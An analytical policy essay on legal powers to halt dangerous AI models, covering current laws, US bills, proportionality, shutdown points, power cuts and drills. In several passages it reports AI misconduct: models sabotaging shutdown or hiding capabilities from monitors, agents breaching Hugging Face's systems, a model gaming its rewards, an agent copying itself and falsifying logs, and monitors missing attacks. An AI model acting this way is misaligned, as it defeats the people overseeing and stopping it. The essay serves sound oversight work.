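Replacing the rule with discretion would not solve this, because the Federal Reserve also delayed under its own flexible criteria. A deadline for deciding whether to act is more promising. Since August 2023, FDIC examiners have had to consider enforcement when a serious concern remains uncorrected at the end of an examination cycle, and to justify in writing any recommendation against it. GAO notes that this requirement would have forced examiners to consider enforcement as early as 2019 against Signature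 Bank, which failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank. But examiners could still have decided against enforcement, so the requirement might have changed nothing. An AI oversight body could adopt the same deadline for safety concerns that a developer leaves unresolved, and have a more senior official make the final decision.

The body should also have to commission an outside review whenever a model causes serious harm without setting off a tripwire. Officials would then have to explain their inaction as well as their halts. Reviews do not guarantee reform. In 2011, GAO recommended that regulators consider more triggers, but the regulators decided not to ask Congress for them, and Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. The law should therefore set a deadline for the body to adopt each recommendation or explain publicly why it has not.

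The opposite danger is that officials will override the rule so often that it no longer binds anyone. This does not seem to have happened with banks before the crisis, since GAO found in 2007 that regulators had generally followed the law in the cases it reviewed. Officials can also avoid a rule without overriding it. In 2008 the Office of Thrift Supervision let the lender IndyMac backdate a capital injection, which kept it in the highest band on paper. An AI tester could similarly repeat an evaluation until the model scored below the threshold. The law should require testers to report every attempt, including the ones they discard.

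Published reasons would make routine overrides easier to detect. If officials lift most holds within a day or two, the threshold is probably too low and the legislature should raise it. If they mostly lift holds for one developer, its competitors will have evidence of favouritism to take to court.

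## Who may order a halt under current laws and bills

Few laws specify who must decide whether a longer halt should follow a short automatic hold. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found a binding requirement to stop a system or service in only seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean acts and Vietnam's AI law. None of the seven fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume.

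The ratio slightly understates how far the law provides for halts, because the forty include thirteen state laws on companion chatbots, as well as company policies and voluntary standards, which could hardly have given a public authority the power to halt a model. But some of the seven are also limited. California's act only requires a developer to revoke the licence of a customer who has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The other six let a public authority order some kind of halt, but only the EU's covers the general-purpose model on which a product is built.

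Congress has not passed any comparable law, but several have been proposed. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) and the FRONTIER Act date from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares a revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft.

| Instrument and status | Signal | Who decides | Measure | Time limit, reasons and review |
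|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, article 93 (in force) | No fixed signal | European Commission | Restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model | No set duration; general EU law governs reasons and review |
| Vietnam's AI law, article 12 (in force) | A serious incident | The competent state agencies | Suspension, recall or reassessment | None in the article |
| Korea's informatization act, article 60 (in force) | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency | Emergency shutdown | No set duration; the company may refuse for good cause |
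| Korea's AI act, article 40 (in force) | A breach of the act's safety duties | Minister of Science and ICT | Order to end or correct the breach | Investigation comes first |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | An incident that has already occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | Anything from suspending accounts to a full shutdown | No expiry; report to Congress; reconsideration, then an appeal court |
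| FRONTIER Act, July text (bill, since revised) | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | About 45 days, then up to 90, renewable; written finding; hearing and court review |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Any planned release of an advanced model | New regulator in the Commerce Department | No release without approval | Independent organisations check the model |
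| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Serious and immediate danger | Secretary of Commerce | Block a release or order a halt | Sponsors promise due process |
| Anthropic's draft (leaked in October) | Imminent risk of mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | A federal court, at Commerce's request | Block release or use | Commerce must prove its case to the court first |

Where a provision mentions no appeal, a developer may still have one under the country's general administrative law.

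### Powers already in force

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make any safety commitments the provider offers in it binding. A provider that ignores the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

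This power applies to a model's availability on the market, so it gives the Commission little control over a training run or a model still in testing. The Commission can't switch a system off either. The Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar control, but Perez points out that no public authority may press it. National authorities have a separate procedure for AI systems that present a risk and break the rules. They give the operator up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system, and act themselves if the operator does not.

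Article 93 doesn't name a test result or incident that would justify a withdrawal, so it is closer to free discretion than to a tripwire. It still improves on the American position in June, because developers at least know that the power exists and who holds it.

Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility for stopping a system more completely than any other national law in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities. The authorities can also order a suspension without waiting for the company to fail to act. Article 12 applies only after something has gone wrong, but a transitional rule lets the authorities stop a system that was already running when the law took effect if it merely poses a risk of serious harm.

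Korea's older act allows a shutdown before anyone is hurt, but it gives this power to the head of every central government agency. Perez doubts that this arrangement would work in an emergency, since no institution exists to prepare for using the power. Each agency may also expect another to act. Korea's newer act, in force since January, lets a single minister order a company to end a breach of its safety duties, but only after an investigation. This power would not cover a model that turned out to be dangerous even though the company had followed every rule.

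China's two measures let regulators suspend AI services, mainly when a provider refuses to correct its conduct. They serve more to control information than to contain dangerous models.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to report critical safety incidents, but neither gives anyone the power to halt a model. A U.S. official who wants to halt one has to use a power created for another purpose, as the Commerce Department did with export controls.

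### The bills before Congress

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. After consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any proportionate measure, up to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights, notify users and confirm that it had complied, and the government would verify its compliance.

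Under the bill, disobeying an order could cost a company $20 million a day. After 25 days, a company that just meets the bill's revenue threshold would owe a year of its AI income. The EU could fine a company with that turnover at most about €15 million.

The sponsors' announcement, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over AI systems that can cause catastrophic harm. The bill itself is narrower, because the Secretary must first determine that an incident has occurred. Four kinds count:

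- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Under this list, a test showing that a model could help someone make a biological weapon would not justify an order. Amazon's report on Fable 5 probably wouldn't either, because it described what a person could get the model to do, and no known damage had followed. The fourth kind of incident, however, requires no damage. An agent deleting files its user wanted to keep might qualify, and only the proportionality requirement would then prevent a drastic order.

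The bill also excludes anything that happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) or other structured testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July during an internal test, so OpenAI could have claimed this exemption. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. A drafter could prevent this dispute by ending the exemption once a test affects anyone outside the test.

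The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the government act on danger without waiting for an incident. According to the *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), published by Representative Lori Trahan's office, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The *FRONTIER Act* sets the threshold for such a risk at harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage. In an emergency, the Secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. The bill-tracking service PolicyRisk reports that this order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and could be renewed. Wilfully disobeying an order could bring up to ten years in prison.

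The order can cover internal use, so it could stop a model that only the developer's own staff and agents are running. Neither article 93 nor a simple ban on release clearly does that.

*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a forum post about the July bill, points out that the government would learn about far more than it could act on. Developers would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds involve no actual harm, while emergency orders are reserved for very large dangers. Some difference is sensible, because a report burdens a developer much less than a halt. But neither duty can work without clear definitions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a similar law requiring companies to report serious cyber incidents, there was still no settled definition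 of which incidents count.

Trahan has since revised the bill. Hashim and colleagues report that Jay Obernolte, the Republican who introduced the original with her, is not formally attached to the new version. The revised bill would still let the government block dangerous models, but it would set no binding federal safety standards.

The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would replace the emergency order with a licence, so nobody could release an advanced model until the regulator had approved it. This is much easier to enforce than a recall, since the public does not yet depend on the model. But it also applies the strong precautionary principle to every model, including the safe ones. If the regulator were understaffed, its backlog would in effect halt releases without anyone having ordered it.

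Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before developers used them internally or released them. Developers would also have to meet federal safety standards. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could limit how fast a developer's models gain capability and require human oversight of its research, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

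*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the bill's power to stop models as a "targeted emergency authority" for serious and immediate dangers. The Secretary of Commerce would get this power almost immediately, but most of the bill would take effect after 18 months. If the length of tasks that models can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow to about 22 times today's level in that time. Until the standards and evaluators were in place, the Secretary would lack most of the evidence on which the use of the emergency power is supposed to rest.

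None of these proposals is law, and earlier ones have stalled. In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would have combined a power to block models with an override of state AI laws. The next day, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Congress had three AI bills and no timetable for a vote on any of them. Support has grown since then. Brett Guthrie, the Republican who chairs the House committee handling the FRONTIER Act, backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

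### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic, the only developer to have had models taken offline by a government order, wanted a judge to make the decision. Politico published the company's confidential draft bill on 16 October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, sets out when the government could block a model's release or use:

1. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent.
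2. It must involve the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
3. It must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.
4. The Commerce Department must petition a federal court and prove its case there.

No other agency or official could suspend a model. Independent evaluators would register with Commerce and check developers' models. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. A developer could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment did not depend on the result. The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

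The draft's numbers follow California's laws and resemble those in the FRONTIER Act, but critics objected to its procedure. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The court would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. State legislatures and state courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk. Commerce could never define what counts as a safe model or set standards for the evaluators, who would certify themselves.

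Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noticed that the draft would require the court to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model alone. The draft mentions only C from the decision rule p × L × r > C. A judge could reach that stage only after finding an imminent risk of a catastrophe, which makes the test less lopsided. But a judge told to consider the harm of a halt may still give it extra weight, and adding the harm of leaving the model alone would take one sentence.

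Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He suggested that later policy proposals would address some of the other complaints. In the reported reply, he did not defend the court procedure or offer to drop it. Hashim credits the draft with good provisions on companies' security, models that escape containment and automated AI research.

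He also thinks a company wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government had targeted it. He is probably right, but the draft can still contain a good idea. Under it, Lutnick would have had to show a judge evidence that the bypass created an imminent risk of a billion-dollar cyberattack, instead of sending his letter of 12 June, and Anthropic could have answered with its comparison of other models.

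The draft's weakness is its slow process. An evaluator who discovers an imminent danger has three days to report it, Commerce must then prepare a detailed case, and the model stays available while the court considers it. The draft also doesn't say how probable a harm must be to count as "foreseeable" or "imminent", so the judge would have to guess. The government would be tempted to break the law in a real emergency, and would probably lose in court if the case were doubtful. The draft therefore protects well against false alarms but would miss more real dangers, which suits the company subject to the only halt so far.

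### Whether anyone should hold the power

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) question the whole idea of a kill switch in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warning that lawmakers want one although it remains dangerously unclear who would use it, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The bills do name who would decide, but the fourth incident in the Kill Switch Act is open-ended, which supports the concern about when use would be justified.

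Even a well-drafted shutdown power is open to objections. A government can threaten to use it, and a developer may give in privately, leaving no order for a court to review. OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request may have been an example. A shutdown can also disrupt services that rely on the model, and it may be incomplete, because copies or agents could keep running on machines that the order does not reach.

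These are strong reasons to limit the power, but they do little to justify leaving it out of legislation. Officials issued the June order without such a statute, and they would keep that improvised power if none were passed.

If the decision is left to developers, they will stop less often than the public would want, because each developer bears all the losses from its own pause but only a fraction of the harm the pause might prevent. Developers do sometimes stop voluntarily, as OpenAI did with part of its work on Astra. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders in a joint letter that companies had not been fully transparent about losing control of unreleased models, and that voluntary openness extends only as far as a company allows. The groups asked for binding government standards.

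The reply works only if the new power replaces the improvised ones. Otherwise, an official with weak evidence will ignore the statute and use whichever law has the loosest requirements, as South Africa's government did during the pandemic. Anthropic's rule that nobody else may suspend a model addresses this problem directly and would be worth copying into a bill with a faster procedure.

### Minister, agency, court or international body

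Most of the American proposals give the decision to a cabinet secretary. A secretary can act within minutes, has access to classified intelligence and may lose office over a serious mistake. But secretaries belong to governments that have friends and enemies among the developers. The Pentagon's existing dispute with Anthropic was enough to cast doubt on the June order, regardless of the evidence for it.

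The Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to consult two other officials. They may contribute useful knowledge, but both serve the same president as the Secretary, and neither can veto the decision. The FDIC's power to refuse a delay in closing a failed bank is a better model.

FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI all place the regulator in the Commerce Department. This is practical because the federal government's AI testers already work there. But the department also exists to promote American business, so it has a reason to go easy on the industry as a whole. It issued the June order too, so it might be harsh with one company and lenient with the others.

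An independent agency, whose heads serve fixed terms and whose budget does not depend on a minister's goodwill, has less reason to favour anyone and is more likely to keep its specialists when the government changes. In the United States its independence might not last, because presidents have dismissed the heads of agencies that Congress meant to protect. An independent agency may also fall under the influence of the companies it supervises, which political scientists call regulatory capture. This risk is high for frontier AI because a handful of developers hold the models and the test data, and employ many of the people able to interpret them. Officials who hope to join one of these companies may hesitate to halt its product.

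Evaluators can also be captured. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that under Anthropic's draft they would compete to offer the least demanding audits at the lowest price. The July FRONTIER Act would have the government license them and the GAO report every year on whether they remained independent of the industry. The SAFE AI Act uses government evaluators instead, so companies wouldn't pay them, but people who work inside a company every day may still come to see its problems as their own. The White House has set up a Super Intelligence Force under the Director of National Intelligence. Hashim and colleagues report that it has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, whose clients would be the companies they audit.

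A body's formal independence makes little difference if it lacks expert staff, because it then has to rely on the developer's own tests. The Institute for Security and Technology examined an earlier proposal that required federal testers to evaluate each model before release but let the developer go ahead if the testers missed a deadline. It concluded that such a requirement binds developers only to the extent that the agency has the staff and tools to keep up. A forum post criticizing the July FRONTIER Act is titled *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

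Courts are the most independent of the bodies that could order a halt, and they have to give reasons for their decisions. But judges can't run technical tests themselves. Unless the law required a judge to defer to someone else's technical findings, the judge would have to choose between two sets of experts within days, and the developer could usually afford more experts. Courts are therefore better suited to deciding whether a halt should continue than whether it should start.

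A halt ordered by an international body could answer the complaint that stopping one country's developers gives an advantage to another's. But none of the international instruments in Perez's survey contains a binding power to stop anything, and Chatham House considers a binding agreement close to impossible at present. Such a body would also need governments to let it inspect their most valuable companies. It could start with a smaller job, such as repeating a disputed test, because a developer would find it harder to call a result political if testers from several countries had also obtained it.

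No single decision-maker is fast, expert and impartial, but a legislature can divide the decision. The most promising combination takes the provisional order from FRONTIER and the judge from Anthropic's draft. An independent agency would run the short automatic hold of about 14 days. A longer hold would need a court order, and the court would have to weigh the harm on both sides. FRONTIER's 45 days are too long for an order based on a preliminary determination, given that the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted only 18 days. If the evidence were too complicated to assess in two weeks, the court could extend the hold once to finish its review.

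Several rules would help to keep the agency independent of both the government and the developers:

- Developers pay a levy at a rate fixed by law, so that neither a minister nor a company can cut the budget after an unwelcome decision.
- The agency chooses and pays the evaluators from that levy.
- The agency's heads serve staggered terms, and appointing them requires some opposition votes, as with Ackerman's oversight committees.
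- The agency publishes every request from a minister about a particular developer, after a short delay if secrecy is necessary.
- Staff own no shares in AI developers and wait a set time before working for one.

The last rule is the hardest to get right because developers pay far more than governments, and a specialist who has to wait two years before returning to the industry may never leave it. A long wait for the few people who sign halt orders and a short one for everyone else would protect the most important decisions without leaving the laboratory short of staff.

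## Choosing a measure that fits and can be carried out

If a full shutdown is the only measure available, officials will either use it too readily or hesitate too long. A tripwire therefore needs a range of measures, each of which someone can carry out at short notice.

### A ladder of measures

| Measure | Danger it answers | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and a deadline to fix | A flaw that few people know about and the developer can repair | Mainly the developer, though the public stays exposed until the repair |
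| Restricting one capability | A specific misuse, such as writing code to attack software | People with a good use for that ability, including security teams |
| Limiting access to vetted users | Misuse by strangers, when trusted users still need the model | Small firms, foreign customers and anyone else the vetting leaves out |
| Delaying release | A danger that tests have not ruled out | The developer and people who would have benefited, but nobody who already relies on the model |
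| Pausing training | A model that is about to gain a dangerous ability, or that endangers its own developer | The developer, whose computers stand idle |
| Withdrawing a model | Misuse or behaviour that no safeguard contains | Every customer at once |
| Stopping hardware | A system that nobody can stop in any other way | Everyone whose work runs on the same machines |

The order is only approximate. Delaying a release, for example, may do less harm than restricting a model that people already use.

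In *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority*, Maldonado argues that the response to the Fable 5 bypass should have started with the least severe measure. Software companies already handle flaws this way. Someone reports the flaw privately, the company gets a set time to repair it, and regulators step in only if the repair fails. Meanwhile, Anthropic could have added extra safeguards around the writing of exploit code. Mythos 5 later returned to vetted users first, which Maldonado takes as proof that narrower options existed. Sacks said the government had asked for a fix first, but no rule set a deadline or defined what counted as a repair.

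The choice also depends on how far along the model is. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) distinguishes between restrictions on training, on running a model, and on post-training, which adapts a trained model. Pausing training does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, but it does little harm to outsiders. Perez notes that Anthropic rolled back some of Mythos Preview's training in February 2026 after finding that the model was gaming its rewards, and froze part of its production training setup in April. Anthropic disclosed neither delay until August.

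Measures can be narrow as well as mild. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. An order to halt one customer's misbehaving agent need not affect anyone else.

A statute could tie each measure to a level of danger. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a voluntary Chinese framework with two such levels. A model that approaches a "yellow line" gets more protection and oversight, and one that crosses a "red line" may face limits on further development or release. China's official emergency guidelines for generative AI sort incidents into four levels of severity, which would allow a finer scale.

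### Proportionality

Courts in Germany, Canada and many other countries use a test called proportionality to judge whether a restriction goes too far. If the aim is legitimate, the measure must also be:

- **suitable**, meaning that it helps to reduce the danger;
- **necessary**, meaning that no milder measure would work as well;
- **balanced**, meaning that the benefit justifies the harm.

Suppose testers find that users can get a widely used model to write code for attacking software. Hospitals and firms rely on the model, as some relied on Fable 5 when it went offline.

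Withdrawing the model is suitable only if attackers can't easily get the same help elsewhere. Maldonado would require the government to show that open or foreign models lack the same ability before it restricts an American hosted model. Officials should have to consider this, but it is too strict as an absolute condition, because the hosted model may be cheaper or easier to misuse than its rivals, and a full comparison could take longer than an emergency allows.

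For the rest of the test, the earlier rule p × L × r > C is not enough, because officials also have to compare measures with each other. If a milder measure averts a share r₁ of the loss at a cost of C₁, and a harsher one averts r₂ at a cost of C₂, the harsher one is better only when

p × L × (r₂ − r₁) > C₂ − C₁.

Suppose blocking the attack-code ability averts 60 percent of the loss and costs 0.5, while withdrawing the model averts 80 percent but costs 6, because the hospitals lose it too. With L at 100 and a 15 percent chance of danger after one positive test, the block is the better choice. Withdrawal averts an expected loss of 12, which would justify its cost if it were the only option, but it averts only 3 more than the block and costs 5.5 more. Withdrawal becomes the better choice when the chance of danger is above 27.5 percent. A second independent positive test would be enough, since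 it raised the chance to 77 percent in the earlier example.

A court would probably reach this result when weighing benefit against harm. Withdrawal would pass a strict necessity test because the block is slightly less effective.

Withdrawing a model does less harm to a hospital that has a second supplier, a manual procedure, or a few hours' notice. An order could also exempt verified hospitals, but only if the developer can tell them apart from other users. Anthropic could not do this with foreign nationals in June. The law should therefore require developers to show before release that they can carry out each of the narrower measures.

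California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Perez found only one other proposal that weighed the downsides of stopping.

### Why one order may not be enough

An AI agent consists of a model and an ordinary computer program that carries out the model's instructions, for instance by sending an email. Different companies often run the two. Perez identifies six places where someone could interrupt such a system:

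| Where to act | Who usually controls it | Limits of a halt there |
|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Developer | The program may still carry out earlier instructions |
| The program's access to tools and services | The business using the agent | The program may try again or find another tool |
| The server running the program | That business or its cloud provider | The program can start again elsewhere |
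| The servers running the model | Developer | The program keeps running, with some actions under way |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who gets chips, not how they run |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The cut may corrupt the logs |

Halting an agent at any of these points does not recall messages it has sent, reverse payments it has made or restore records it has changed. An order should therefore require the companies to list what the agent has done, cancel whatever is still pending and warn the people affected.

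None of the laws in Perez's survey provides for a halt at several points at once, and none in force covers the servers, the processors or the power supply. Perez wants a plan, agreed before deployment, that binds every company needed to carry out a halt, and an emergency power to give orders to computing providers. Without these, a halt would depend on goodwill, as did the effort to contain the Conficker worm, which spread across the internet from 2008. Security firms, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but nobody could compel them to help.

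Giving more people the power to stop a system also gives an impostor more people to imitate. Perez cites an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely copied its owner's display name. Companies need a secure way to check that a stop order is real, one that does not involve the agent.

### The Brown University study on cutting the power

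*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the electricity fast enough to stop an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. Brown University's Climate Solutions Lab published the white paper on 28 October.

The main obstacle to cutting an industrial site's power is legal. According to Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug* (2026), power grid rules do not provide for urgently disconnecting such a site, or for a danger that starts in one building and harms people thousands of miles away. The best-known federal emergency power over electricity was designed for the opposite purpose. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants and transmission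 facilities in a war or an emergency.

Colgan and colleagues treat a power cut as the last of six steps, because it is the least precise and the most costly:

1. The developer or the business using the system detects the problem.
2. Companies voluntarily disconnect the system from the network or cancel its passwords and keys.
3. The developer shuts down the model.
4. The data centre's operator shuts down the facility.
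5. Network companies cut the connections under compulsion.
6. A utility, grid operator or government cuts the power.

In one scenario, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for commercial cyber operations and runs it in rented data centre space. The resulting agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and feeds the firm false logs. The model's original developer has no control over the adapted version. If the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic way to stop the agent is a court order, which may come after the agent has copied itself elsewhere.

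Even a lawful power cut might not shut down data centres, because they have backup power. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Gottlieb's *DATA CENTERS AND OUTAGES* reports that a substation fire in Virginia in the summer of 2025 left data centres on backup power for several days. Some new sites will hardly need the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cites a count of 12 projects with on-site power as their main supply and about 10.6 gigawatts of announced capacity, though some face delays.

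The study covers only US authority over data centres that run models. It sets aside the most extreme emergencies, in which officials might simply ignore the law, and accepts that a power cut is unlikely to work against an agent that can move faster than an order can be carried out. Within those limits, it gives a good reason to direct emergency powers at data centre operators before utilities. An operator can also switch off the backup supply, and may be able to isolate the relevant machines without cutting off everyone else's.

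Controls inside the chips might eventually make this easier. One 2024 proposal would make advanced chips stop working unless someone regularly renewed their licence. But Barnett and colleagues rate the technical readiness of such controls as low, while they consider data-centre controls ready to use.

### Models that nobody can recall

Withdrawing a model works only while the developer controls every copy, which is no longer the case once the weights are public. A government could still ask websites to stop offering the download and cloud companies to refuse to run the model. These requests would slow casual users more than determined ones. None of the laws in Perez's survey applies to the sites that distribute models.

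The time to act on an open model is therefore before publication, as Maldonado also argues. This has three consequences for a tripwire:

- Testing has to finish before the weights come out. For a hosted model, some tests could continue after release because the developer can still withdraw it.
- The threshold should be lower than for a hosted model with the same abilities, since nobody can correct a miss.
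- Testers should examine the model with its safeguards removed. Barnett and colleagues rate methods for preventing others from retraining a model to unlock dangerous abilities as low in readiness, so a tester should assume that somebody will do it.

These rules would burden researchers and small companies that depend on free models. A developer could reduce the risk by offering a new model as a hosted service for some months before publishing it. Outsiders would then have time to find dangerous uses while the developer could still withdraw the model. Theft has the same effect as publication, so an oversight body should also check how well developers protect the weights of their closed models.

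### Stopping safely and keeping the records

In a chemical plant, cutting the power at the wrong moment can cause the explosion or toxic leak that the operators wanted to prevent. Trained staff therefore shut the plant down in a fixed order, and automatic systems bring it to a defined safe state if a measurement crosses a threshold. Under American workplace safety law, a court that stops a dangerous operation must let people stay to close it down "in a safe and orderly manner".

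An agent that stops halfway through a job may likewise leave a payment without a matching record or a hospital's schedule half changed. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt "in a safe state" but doesn't define the term. A reasonable definition for an agent would be that it can't start new actions, its access to outside services is closed, and a named person has taken over every unfinished task.

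A court needs records to judge the order, and engineers need them to find the fault. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to preserve telemetry (the automatic record of what the system did) as well as the weights. China's 2026 rules on human-like AI services require a provider that stops a service over a major security threat to store the records. But copying files during an emergency takes time, and an agent with enough access might alter them. Continuously sending the logs to a separate system that the agent cannot reach is safer, because it preserves them even if the stop is abrupt.

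The stopping mechanism also needs protection. In 2017 investigators found malware that could reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

### Drills

People may not press a stop button even when one is within reach. In February 2026 an escalator near Boston trapped a man, and riders walked past for more than twenty minutes without using the marked button beside them. He later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign telling riders to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two accidents are too few to prove that the campaign made the difference. Trained professionals also hesitate. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every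 one.

AI companies have tested whether they would notice a problem. For its report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks past its automated monitoring ten times. Half of the attacks went undetected in all ten runs, and the monitoring caught only 8 in every run. OpenAI has calculated that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders must now pause suspicious activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

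These exercises deal mainly with detection. A full drill would begin with a mock order and measure how long each company takes to confirm that it has stopped its part of the system. It would also check whether the logs survive and whether a hospital can carry on without the model. Stock exchanges already run similar rehearsals of trading halts with large trading firms.

The oversight body should run the drills, because a developer that designs its own will be tempted to make them easy. It should choose the scenario, keep the date secret and include cloud providers, data centres and some major customers. The first drills can use a test copy of the model, and later ones can use a small share of real traffic, excluding hospitals' live systems.

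A failed drill shows that a halt might not work, but not that the model is dangerous, so withdrawing the model from everyone would be disproportionate. Whoever caused the failure should have a fixed time to correct it before a repeat drill, including the oversight body if it sent the order to the wrong person. If the developer was at fault, it should not release a more capable model or give its agents wider access until it passes. After a second failure, the oversight body could limit the model to customers who have shown they can manage without it.

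## Explaining the order at speed

A drill can show whether a halt order would reach every company in time. When the order is real, the oversight body also has to tell those companies why they must stop, often while it is still checking its evidence.

Having to write down the reasons for an order disciplines officials, because they may notice that the evidence falls short when they name the test result and the threshold. The developer needs the reasons to repair the model or show that the test was wrong, and a court can't judge an order without knowing what it was meant to achieve. Customers need to know what would end the halt so they can decide whether to wait or find another supplier.

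Lutnick's June 2026 letter did little of this, and the two sides still disagree about what the government told Anthropic. Maldonado reports that the company denied receiving details of a bypass that produced a harmful result. A written statement of the evidence would have prevented that dispute.

### Hornbeck v. Salazar

On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, killed 11 workers. Oil poured from the well for almost three months. The president asked Interior Secretary Ken Salazar for a safety report within 30 days, and it came out on 27 May. The next day Salazar suspended drilling of new deepwater wells for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells.

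Hornbeck Offshore Services, whose ships supply drilling rigs, sued on 7 June with about 40 other companies. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium on 22 June, the day after the hearing. His ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana's *Hornbeck Offshore Services, L.L.C. v. Salazar* (2010), praises many of the report's safety recommendations. But he found that the government had probably acted arbitrarily, because its explanation did not connect the facts to such a broad ban:

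- The report dealt with Deepwater Horizon and did not analyse the danger from the other rigs, most of which had passed an inspection since the explosion.
- It seemed to treat deep water as starting at 1,000 feet, but the notice to companies put the line at 500 feet.
- It did not estimate how long the new safety measures would take, so nothing supported a period of six months.
- Nothing suggested that Salazar had considered a milder measure, such as suspending each rig until it met the new rules.
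- The report's summary claimed that seven engineering experts had peer-reviewed its recommendations. Five of them publicly rejected the blanket moratorium, which officials had added after the experts' final review.

One possible reason for the 500-foot line was that rigs have to float in deeper water, and the summary recommended a moratorium on floating rigs. But nobody had written this reason next to the number, and the documents that government lawyers later produced did not persuade the judge.

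Feldman asked whether all airplanes are dangerous because one was. In Earthjustice's *Court Lifts Moratorium, Green Lights More Deepwater Drilling in the Gulf*, the environmental lawyer David Guest answers that if a 747 crashed, it would be reasonable to ground the fleet until investigators knew the cause. Guest's comparison is better for the first weeks after a disaster, if the other rigs share the suspect equipment. The government had some evidence of this from a study in which the blades meant to cut the drill pipe in an emergency had failed on three of the six rigs tested. An order based on that shared weakness would have been much easier to defend.

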